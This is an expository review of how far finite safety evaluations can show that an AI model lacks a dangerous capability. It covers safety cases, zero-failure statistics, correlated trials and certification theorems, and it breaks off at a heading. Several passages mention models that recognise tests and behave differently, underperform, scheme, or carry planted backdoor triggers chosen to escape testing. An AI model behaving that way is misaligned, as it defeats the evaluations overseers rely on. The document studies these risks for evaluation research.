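Before releasing a model, a developer may need to show that it can't do something dangerous, such as help an amateur break into a power company's computers. Nobody can test this on a real power company, so evaluators use a proxy task, such as attacking a practice system. They count a trial as a failure if the dangerous behaviour appears and as clean if it doesn't, so in a hacking test the model fails when its attack works. Developers hope for a long run of clean trials, from which they want to infer that the model can't help with attacks nobody tested.

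### From a threat to a test score

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to hacking. Its template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Developers relied mostly on such arguments at the time.

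The template gets from a broad claim to a test score in five steps:

1. Split cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Developers can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so for these they monitor the model after release and prepare to withdraw it.
2. List the ways in which the model could do harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
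3. Choose proxy tasks and a threshold score. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a target system. The threshold depends on how well people of different skill levels do on the same challenges.
4. Decide how to run the tests. The model can work alone as an agent, work with some human oversight, or assist human participants.
5. Run the tests, and argue that the score reflects the best the model can do.

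Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the capability of concern. The other inferences in the template also depend on correlations, though less explicitly.

| Inference | What has to go together |
|---|---|
| A model that can't carry out the easiest attacks can't carry out harder ones | Difficulty for people and difficulty for models |
| A low score on the challenges means little help in a real attack | Scores on challenges and success in real attacks |
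| A score below an apprentice's means less help than an apprentice would give | What a given score implies for a person and for a model |
| The result holds for other ways of using the model | Results under different test set-ups |
| Attackers won't get more out of the model than the evaluators did | The best results of evaluators and of attackers |

An evaluator can justify the second inference in two ways. The challenges may resemble steps that a real attack requires, or results on them may only predict success at those steps. Resemblance is the stronger justification. If the attack requires finding a certain kind of flaw, a model that can't find such flaws can't carry it out, whatever the correlation across other models. But this argument works only if there is no other route to the same harm.

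Goemans and colleagues also list reasons why the argument might fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure could pick tasks that the model does badly on, and separate skills could combine to make the model more capable than its individual scores suggest. They mention testing whether people can accurately forecast how results will carry over to new conditions as one remedy.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities instead. If each of the five inferences in the table has a 95% chance of being sound and the inferences are independent, the chance that all five are sound is 77%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

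Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, where scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that either the tests must cover every relevant capability, or poor results on existing tests must strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. They add that the transfer of ability between related tasks is often not straightforward.

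### What a count of zero establishes

If each trial has the same failure rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate $p_0$, supposes that the true rate is at least that high, and rejects this if it would make the observed results too unlikely. With no failures and a 5% chance of error, the evaluator can claim that the rate is below $p_0$ if

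$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05.$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the two sides are equal:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean run gives an estimated rate of zero but doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out. An evaluator needs 299 clean trials to bound the rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

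Like evaluators, attackers can try many times. If the model fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. A clean test therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluator did.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the failure rate is either 1%, which the evaluator considers unsafe, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.07. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts, so it can provide a good deal of evidence about common harms but very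 little about rare ones.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which can stop early and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. A fixed-length test needs 628 trials and allows two failures. The sequential test stops once the results so far are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other. This takes about 325 trials if there are no failures, and roughly 390 on average if the true rate is 0.1%.

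Testing more capabilities creates more chances to wrongly conclude that one is absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, it raises the number of clean trials required for each capability from 299 to 528. A developer who will release the model only if all ten tests are clean doesn't need this correction, because if any capability is present at a rate of 1% or more, its own 299-trial test has at most a 5% chance of coming out clean.

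Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

### Repeated runs of the same variant

An evaluator may reach 300 trials by running 30 variants ten times each. These trials are worth fewer than 300 independent ones if a model that stays clean once on a variant tends to stay clean every time. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between runs of the same variant, which is 0 if the variant makes no difference and 1 if each variant always or never produces a failure. With $m$ runs of each variant, the usual approximation for the effective number of trials is

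$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials ($300/5.5$), so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.3%.

Kaur warns that this is only a rule of thumb, because the formula corrects the variance of an average and wasn't designed for zero counts. The alternative is a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate differ between variants. With $\rho = 0.5$ and an average failure rate $p$, the chance that all ten runs of a variant are clean is

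$$\prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1 - \frac{p}{j}\right) \approx 1 - 2.9\,p.$$

Ten independent runs would show no failures with probability of about $1 - 10p$, so ten correlated runs provide roughly as much evidence as three independent ones. The upper bound across the 30 variants is then 3.4%.

| Correlation within a variant | Effective trials | Upper bound, approximation | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
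| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An evaluator can't tell from clean results which row applies. Estimating $\rho$ means comparing how much results vary between variants with how much they vary within one, and if every trial is clean, there is no variation to compare. An average failure rate of zero fits the data perfectly whatever $\rho$ is. The evaluator has to estimate $\rho$ from other models that do fail on these variants, or assume the worst and accept a bound of 9.5%, which only testing more variants would lower.

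Kaur gives an example of such clustering from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses were more harmful than the refusal. Such a prompt would be very unlikely if failures were spread evenly over all 1,640 responses. The card doesn't report the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

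Results cluster even more strongly when a human expert tries to break a model's safeguards and adapts each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial. A second trial would need a different expert, starting over with no information from the first.

### An untested domain that may share the tested rate

These bounds apply only to the kind of task the evaluator tested. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. One such assumption is a probability that an untested domain has the same failure rate as a tested one.

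Suppose that before any tests the evaluator expects a failure rate of 10% in each domain, with a Beta(1, 9) prior. This distribution has density $9(1-p)^8$, which puts most of the probability on low rates. The evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the two domains share a single rate. Otherwise, the untested domain has a separate rate, drawn independently from the same prior. After $n$ clean trials in the tested domain, the expected failure rates are

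$$\text{tested: } \frac{1}{10+n}, \qquad \text{untested: } 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10+n} + 0.1 \times 0.1.$$

| Clean trials in the tested domain | Expected rate, tested domain | Expected rate, untested domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.0% |

The first thousand trials greatly reduce the expected rate in both domains. The next nine thousand reduce it another tenfold in the tested domain but hardly change it in the untested one. The 1% that remains in the untested domain comes entirely from the possibility that the rates are separate, and it equals the probability of separate rates multiplied by the prior mean.

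The average also doesn't show how bad the separate case could be. After 1,000 clean trials, the evaluator can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.3% in the tested domain, but only that it is below 7.4% in the untested domain.

The clean trials leave the 90% unchanged, which is easy to prove. If the domains share a rate, that rate has a Beta(1, 9) prior, so the probability of $n$ clean trials is

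$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, 9(1-p)^8 \, dp = \frac{9}{9+n}.$$

If the rates are separate, the tested domain's rate still has a Beta(1, 9) prior, so the probability is again $9/(9+n)$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.9 \times \frac{9}{9+n}}{0.9 \times \frac{9}{9+n} + 0.1 \times \frac{9}{9+n}} = 0.9.$$

The same cancellation happens for any results from the tested domain, including failures, because both assumptions give those results the same probability.

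Trials in the other domain do change the 90% probability of a shared failure rate. If the evaluator follows the 1,000 clean trials with 20 clean trials in that domain, the probability rises to about 97%, and the expected failure rate there drops from 1.1% to 0.2%. Another 9,000 clean trials in the first domain would lower that expected rate far less. If the first of the 20 trials had been a failure, the probability of a shared rate would have dropped to 8% and the expected failure rate in the second domain would have risen to about 17%.

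Priors of this kind come from clinical trials. *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2015) developed one for trials that test a drug in several groups of patients at once. Each group's response rate either comes from a distribution it shares with other groups or has its own prior. This is looser than the calculation above, in which related domains have exactly the same rate. According to *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, statisticians rarely have strong evidence about whether a group belongs with the others, so they often start with a 50% probability that it does. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* explains that the weights on the two possibilities then depend on both the prior and the data.

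In a clinical trial, each group eventually has its own patients, so a poor initial guess matters less as results come in. An untested domain has no results to correct the guess, so the conclusion continues to depend on it. Earlier models with results in both domains could help set the probability, as long as the evaluator compares their failure rates and not just their rankings.

### Tests that miss together

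The same problem can affect tests within one domain. Evaluators use elicitation (prompts, tools and further training) to get a model to show what it can do. If the elicitation is too weak, every test that relies on it may miss the same capability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original evaluators could have added thousands of similar problems and still obtained an estimate of 5%, only a very precise one, because the old scaffold would have limited the model on those problems too.

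In a simple example, an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it, there is a 10% chance that the elicitation method can't reveal it. Otherwise, each test has an independent 30% chance of revealing it. After ten clean tests, the probability that the model has the capability is 3.0%. After a hundred it is 2.4%, and further tests of this kind can't bring it lower. If the evaluator wrongly treated all the misses as independent, the probability would be 1.1% after ten tests and practically zero after a hundred.

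*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes the highest level of danger that any test reveals as a lower limit on the true level. If the tests have a constant sensitivity $r$ per unit of danger, the chance of missing the top $g$ units is $e^{-rg}$. With $r = 1$ and $g = 2$, that is 14%, and doubling the sensitivity cuts it to 2%. Here, $r$ is the sensitivity at one level given that tests at all higher levels found nothing. Evaluators who measure each test's sensitivity separately will overestimate $r$ if the tests share a weakness, because a miss at one level then makes a miss at the next more likely.

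A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This has the same effect on the statistics, because one hidden cause determines many results. Kaur argues that if a single strategy governs the model's behaviour in every test, the tests together can't provide more information about its safety than the strategy itself does. Goemans and colleagues thought such deception very unlikely in the leading models of 2024. Balesni and colleagues list three ways to argue that a model isn't deceiving its testers: showing that it can't, monitoring it for signs of deception, or training it on good solutions to similar tasks so that it stops underperforming. They describe this research as early-stage.

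A positive control can detect weak elicitation. Evaluators apply the same procedure to a reference model known to have the capability and record how often they find it. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that produces a failure in 90% of capable models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result then divides the odds of danger by nine. If the procedure produced a failure in 90% of both, a clean result wouldn't change the odds, so evaluators need to know the failure rate in safe models as well as in capable ones. A positive control doesn't help much if the target model recognises tests and the reference model doesn't.

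### Whether proxy tasks can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that a failure is conclusive, because it shows that the model has at least that much capability, but they argue that clean results cannot establish an upper limit. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have seen a model's best performance, and later tools or training might improve it. A model that has most of the skills for an attack might pick up the missing ones from material supplied during use. Evaluators may also overlook whole categories of threat and so have no proxy tasks for them.

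Barnett and Thiergart also object to using proxy tasks as early warnings about future models. Developers hope that a model will acquire a simpler "precursor" skill well before the dangerous one. They argue that a third factor could produce both skills at the same time. A strong correlation across past models doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show which skill comes first or how long the gap between them will be.

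Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes comparing evaluators with particular attackers, so supporters of proxy tasks don't need to know the best performance anyone could ever get from a model. Evaluators assemble a team at least as capable as those attackers, such as 100 full-time contractors standing in for people who act alone, and see what the team can make the model do. The team can repeat the tests with better methods when the research community publishes them. The developer can still respond to a worse result if the model runs only on its servers, but not once others have a copy.

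Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse of current models if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, though they think evaluations in 2024 fell well short. Their claim that evaluations can't set upper limits on capabilities is therefore too broad when it comes to misuse by weak attackers. It is more convincing for misuse by well-funded states, and for AI systems acting on their own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator brought out.

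A second reply is to leave a margin for error. For inability arguments, *Safety Cases* (2024) requires a large margin because later tools could make a model more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds.

Suppose a model's proxy score and real capability follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, and the model is dangerous if its real capability is at least one standard deviation above what the evaluator expected. Before any test, the chance of danger is 16%. It falls to 8% if the model scores exactly as expected on the proxy, and to 0.9% if it scores one standard deviation below expectation. With a correlation of 0.5, the two figures are 12% and 4%, so a weaker proxy needs a larger margin below expectation to give the same assurance.

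The margin also has to cover improvements in elicitation, which can be very large. In the Naptime example, the score rose from 5% to 71%, an increase of 3.8 units of log-odds. A developer who had set the danger threshold at 50% and judged a score of 5% to be safely below it would have been proved wrong by a single change of scaffold.

### Inability arguments since 2024

As models improve, it gets harder to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described an early case in biology. On a set of questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% within months of the test's release, close to the human experts' score of roughly 79%. After a score like that, the developer can no longer cite the test as evidence of inability, though the score doesn't prove that the model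 is dangerous.

If developers switch to harder proxy tasks, a clean result is weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, because a model that can't solve a very hard challenge may still be able to carry out a simpler real attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this problem in a checklist for cyber inability arguments and gives the example of a developer who replaces a particularly difficult proxy task with an easier one.

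Later safety cases kept the proxy tasks but described their limits more openly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as strong evidence about whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but acknowledges that the thresholds can be abstract and that evaluators can't observe the real harm. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) breaks manipulation into the skills it requires and pairs each with a benchmark and a threshold. Low scores support the claim that an attempt at manipulation would fail, but the developer must also consider tools and training that someone might add after release.

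By 2026, some safety cases gave inability only a supporting role. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches an argument with three separate parts, one of them inability, that together are meant to show a probability of harm below 1 in 40,000. The evidence for inability consists of expert judgments marked as low confidence. The paper says that this part is expected to be dropped from future versions and that the overall figure needs more justification. Three independent parts could reach that figure if each had about a 3% chance of being wrong. But if a single cause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of undermining all three, the total risk would be at least 40 times the target.

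For certain risks, some developers no longer rely on their models being incapable of harm. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cyber risk, and was relying on several layers of safeguards. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A developer can't argue that a model like that lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they couldn't rule out some dangerous capabilities in their own models.

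## What finite tests can certify: the theorems of Wu, Sima and Szpankowski

Better tests can reveal capabilities that earlier ones missed, as the Naptime scaffold did. But some claims about a model may be impossible to establish with any feasible set of tests. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out mathematically which claims an evaluator can establish. They don't use a prior, so their guarantees have to hold for every model in a given class, including models nobody would expect to encounter.

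### A claim about a whole family of tasks

Wu and colleagues define a capability as a summary of a model's responses across a family of tasks. For addition, the family contains every pair of numbers, and the capability might be the share of pairs the model adds correctly, or whether it adds them all correctly. The evaluator sees a finite number of scored answers and can't look inside the model. They can choose each question based on earlier answers and ask questions from outside the family.

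The paper's positive results are about estimating a model's failure rates in $m$ environments at once. An environment is a probability distribution over test items, such as the mix of questions that one customer's staff would ask. A test procedure is reliable if, for every possible model, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that all $m$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true failure rates. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution exactly, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

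### Environments with nothing in common

If the environments share no items, the number of tests $n$ has to grow at least in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$:

$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Doubling the number of environments doubles the number of tests required, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues let each environment consist of one question, which the model answers partly at random. A separate coin flip for each environment sets the model's failure probability there to either $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$. An estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability shows how the coin landed, and finding that out takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries. The coins are independent, so results from 19 environments give no information about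 the twentieth. The same bound applies to estimating only the worst environment's failure rate, because any environment could be the worst.

Under the coin-flip prior, every correlation between environments is zero. Lockhart says such priors "deny learning". A guarantee that covers every possible model must also hold under this prior.

### One sample for several environments

When environments share items, one test can count towards several failure rates. The evaluator draws all items from a single distribution $q$ and reweights the results for each environment. If an item makes up 2% of the sample but 6% of environment $i$, its result counts three times in the estimate for that environment. These weighted estimates are right on average, but they are noisy if a few results have very large weights. For an environment with distribution $p_i$, the noise depends on

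$$1 + \chi^2(p_i \,\|\, q) = \sum_z \frac{p_i(z)^2}{q(z)},$$

where the sum runs over all items $z$. It equals 1 if the sample has the same distribution as the environment, and it grows as the two diverge.

The evaluator wants a $q$ that covers even the worst-covered environment reasonably well. The chi-squared radius $V$ measures how well the best choice does:

$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i \,\|\, q).$$

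Wu and colleagues prove that the evaluator can estimate all $m$ failure rates with

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

tests, where $O$ means "at most some constant times". The quantity $1+V$ works like an effective number of environments.

### An example with 20 environments

Suppose first that 20 environments have no items in common. If a share $w_i$ of the sample comes from environment $i$, the evaluator does best by copying that environment's own proportions within the share. Every item from the environment then has weight $1/w_i$, and the sum above also equals $1/w_i$. The 20 shares add up to 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/20, and the sum for that environment is at least 20. Equal shares make every environment's sum exactly 20, so $1+V = 20$.

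Now suppose that half of each environment's probability lies on a common set of items, with the same proportions in every environment, and the other half on a private set. Let $a$ be the share of the sample that comes from the common set. The private sets are interchangeable, so the evaluator divides the rest equally, and each gets $(1-a)/20$. For every environment,

$$1 + \chi^2 = \frac{0.5^2}{a} + \frac{0.5^2}{(1-a)/20} = \frac{1}{4a} + \frac{5}{1-a}.$$

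Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-a)/a = \sqrt{20}$, so $a \approx 0.18$. The minimum is

$$1 + V = \frac{(1+\sqrt{20})^2}{4} \approx 7.5.$$

The evaluator should take about 18% of the sample from the common set and 4.1% from each private set. The common set gets more tests than any private set because its results count for all 20 environments. Sampling from the average of the environments would put half of the tests on the common set and give 10.5 instead of 7.5.

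With a common share $s$, the same calculation gives $1 + V = \left(s + (1-s)\sqrt{m}\right)^2$. The last column below shows how many tests are enough for all 20 estimates to be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. These numbers come from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to separate averages for common and private items.

| Share of each environment on common items | $1+V$ | Tests for all 20 environments |
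|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 26,700 |
| 25% | 13.0 | 17,400 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 4,700 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2,400 |

Sharing half of the items never saves more than three quarters of the tests, because each new environment still has a private half to test.

Wu and colleagues' own estimator also handles environments that overlap in more complicated ways. It splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. But the constants in their proof are loose. In the half-shared case, each block would need about 24,000 tests, and the procedure uses several blocks, so following it literally would take more tests than testing every environment separately. The theorem is useful for understanding how the required number of tests grows, but not for choosing how many to run.

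### How far the chi-squared radius can be trusted

Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests must grow with $V$, but only for procedures that meet an extra condition: no environment may put vastly more probability on some very rare items than the sampling distribution does.

Without that condition, chi-squared can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose the evaluator wants an estimate within 5 points of the true score, and one environment puts 0.5% of its probability on items that make up only one in eight million of the sample. Those items alone raise $\chi^2$ to about 200, yet ignoring them would add at most half a point of error. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a modified measure would avoid this problem.

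They also show that no procedure can avoid the factor $\log m$ in general. In the families they construct, the number of tests must grow in proportion to $\log m$ even though $V$ is at most 1. This growth is slow, since going from 20 environments to 400 only doubles $\log m$.

A finite number of tests can suffice even for an infinite family of environments if its members are similar enough. Suppose each prompt has $k$ yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same probability, and environments differ only in that probability. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 features there are $2^{100}$ possible prompts, but $1+V$ is at most about 13.

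### Errors in a small untested set

These results concern average failure rates, but people often make stronger claims about rule-based skills, such as that a model can add any two numbers. Wu and colleagues show that a black-box evaluator, who sees only the model's answers, can't in general establish such claims with any feasible number of questions.

A model might correctly add every pair of whole numbers below 100,000, except when the first number is 52,417 and the second is between 30,000 and 31,000. It would fail on 1,001 of the 10 billion possible questions. An evaluator who doesn't know where the errors are and asks a million questions would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

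The paper's theorem describes a model as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, with $n$ input bits. The circuit outputs 1 on inputs where the model fails, and the evaluator tries to estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$. If the evaluator asks at most $T$ questions and

$$T\,(2M+1) \le \frac{2^n}{4},$$

then no procedure can achieve this with probability 2/3 for every circuit above a modest size. The proof has four steps:

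1. Flip a coin. On heads, the model is perfect. On tails, it fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs in a random position.
2. The chance that any of the $T$ questions lands in the block is at most $T(2M+1)/2^n$, which is no more than 1/4. So even on tails, the evaluator sees only correct answers at least 3/4 of the time.
3. After seeing only correct answers, the evaluator has to name one number of failures. The true number is 0 or $2M+1$, and no estimate is within $M$ of both.
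4. The evaluator is therefore wrong at least half the time whenever the block stays hidden, which makes the total chance of error at least $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$. That is more than the permitted 1/3.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all correct and so don't indicate where to look. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either. A circuit can check whether a number lies in a given range with two comparisons, so even quite small circuits can contain a hidden block.

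By the theorem, counting the failures in five-digit addition to within 500 takes more than about 2.5 million questions. That is feasible, but this requirement grows quickly with the number of digits. Suppose a model for 20-digit addition fails whenever the first number has one particular secret value. The evaluator would need about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ questions to have a 25% chance of finding it, which would take around 800 years at a billion questions per second.

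The theorem still allows us to estimate a failure rate. In the first example, the rate is one in ten million, and random trials with no failures would correctly show that it is low, but not that it is zero.

### Structure that links tested and untested questions

An evaluator can rule out hidden errors if they know something about how answers to different questions are related. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of the input bits are 1. If the evaluator knows that a model errs exactly where some parity function outputs 1, then the model is either perfect or wrong on exactly half of all inputs. A model that is wrong on half has less than a one in a million chance of answering 20 random questions correctly.

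Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers a harder case, in which the developer may have trained the model on the test items, so the model could have memorised the right answers to them. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's answers to those items can estimate performance accurately only if a small number of items makes up most of what users ask.

This condition is sometimes realistic. Talwar cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 10,000 words made up nearly 93% of all word occurrences. If someone tested a text-to-speech system on all of those words, its behaviour on the remaining words could change the overall failure rate by only about 7 percentage points. Memorisation isn't a problem here, since a system that has memorised the common words will also get them right for users.

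When there are too many items for this, the evaluator can sometimes use self-correctors, a technique from program testing. Suppose the correct answers are known to follow a parity rule, but nobody knows the right answer for a particular input $x$. The evaluator picks a random input $r$ and creates a third input by flipping the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a 1. Under any parity rule, the right answers for $r$ and the third input determine the right answer for $x$. The evaluator can therefore compare the model's direct answer for $x$ with the answer implied by its other two, and repeat this with several choices of $r$.

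Talwar proves that such comparisons, together with some items whose answers are known, can give useful estimates of the failure rate without answers for the fresh items. But the comparisons require a task with the right mathematical structure. The closest current practice Talwar mentions is shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions.

### Guarantees and priors

In Wu and colleagues' positive results, testing in one environment provides evidence about another only through the items they share. Suppose an evaluator has tested the shared items thoroughly and found that the model fails on 10% of them. A new environment has half of its probability on these items and half on untested items. The model's failure rate there is between 5%, if it never fails on the untested items, and 55%, if it always does. Each value in between is possible for some model, so a guarantee that holds for all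 models can't be any narrower.

A correlated prior can give a much narrower range, but only because it adds an assumption about which models are plausible. If the evaluator believes that the failure rate on the private items is between 5% and 20%, the range for the new environment narrows from 5% to 55% down to 7.5% to 15%. If the model is unusual, the narrower range can be wrong, while the wider one will still be right.

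In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues derive formal guarantees for unseen tasks by assuming that a table of models' scores has low rank, which BenchPress also relies on. These guarantees can cover tasks that share no items with the tested ones, but they don't hold for every possible table of scores.

An evaluator's confidence that a model has no hidden errors can also come mostly from the prior rather than from the test results. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the five-digit addition model is perfect and a 50% probability that it has a hidden block of 1,001 errors. A million correct answers reduce the probability of the block only to about 47%. An evaluator who started with a 0.1% probability of the block would end with about 0.09%.

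### Whether trained models are worst cases

We have good reasons to start with a low probability for a block like the one at 52,417. Ordinary training wouldn't reward a model for treating that number differently. A model that adds by a general method would have to learn an exception that made its answers worse.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, so models with around 10 million parameters couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers found the same basic steps in the internal calculations of all 27 accurate models that could add, which makes arbitrary exceptions less plausible but doesn't exclude them. When they kept only the parts they had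 identified in one five-digit model, it retained 94% of its accuracy, so their account of the mechanism is too incomplete to rule out one error per million questions.

The errors of larger models also follow patterns. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models from 2025 and earlier 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most errors came from shifting one number sideways or carrying incorrectly when a column added up to 9 or 10, and these two types made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carrying mistakes looked largely independent, with roughly the same chance $p$ at each such column. If so, a problem with $n$ such columns has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of containing no carrying errors, and an evaluator could estimate $p$ on short sums to forecast results on longer ones.

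But an evaluator has to know the pattern to use it. For longer numbers, GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. Someone who tested only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy at 31 or 61. A Gaussian process whose kernel assumes that neighbouring lengths give similar results would smooth over the difference. And more than a third of GPT-5's errors fitted neither of the two main types.

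Trained models can also have rare errors concentrated in one kind of question. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer model that was 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For example, it answered 901 for 555 + 446. In 15-digit addition, a random question has about a 1 in 200 trillion chance of requiring a carry from the last column through all the others. Even if a model failed every such question, a million random tests would almost certainly not include one.

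Questions that are rare in tests can also be common in use. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. If snow appears in 0.1% of the tests, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. It takes the same number of failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the sample covers the owner's environment very badly, with $1+\chi^2$ of at least 1,000 if every trip is snowy. An evaluator who thought of snow in advance could run more tests in it.

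Deliberate sabotage is closer to the theorem's worst case. Someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, has good reason to choose a trigger that testers won't guess. A low prior probability based on ordinary training doesn't apply to such a model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number that users will send. This can give warning of failures too rare to appear in the tests. But it assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones and that the extreme cases follow a regular statistical pattern. A secret trigger would break that pattern, and the tested queries would not reveal it.

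The failures with long carries were easier to deal with. Quirke and colleagues knew how addition works, so they could identify the difficult questions and add many of them to the training data. They point out that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so an evaluator has much less information about where rare errors might be.

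## How a wrong correlation changes the conclusion

An evaluator who can't get a guarantee for every possible model has to rely on a prior, and the forecast then depends on the prior's correlations. In an invented example, a model has results on ten tasks, measured without noise, and none on an eleventh. The evaluator's prior gives each task a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in log-odds, and gives every pair of tasks the same correlation $r$.

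### The forecast for the eleventh task

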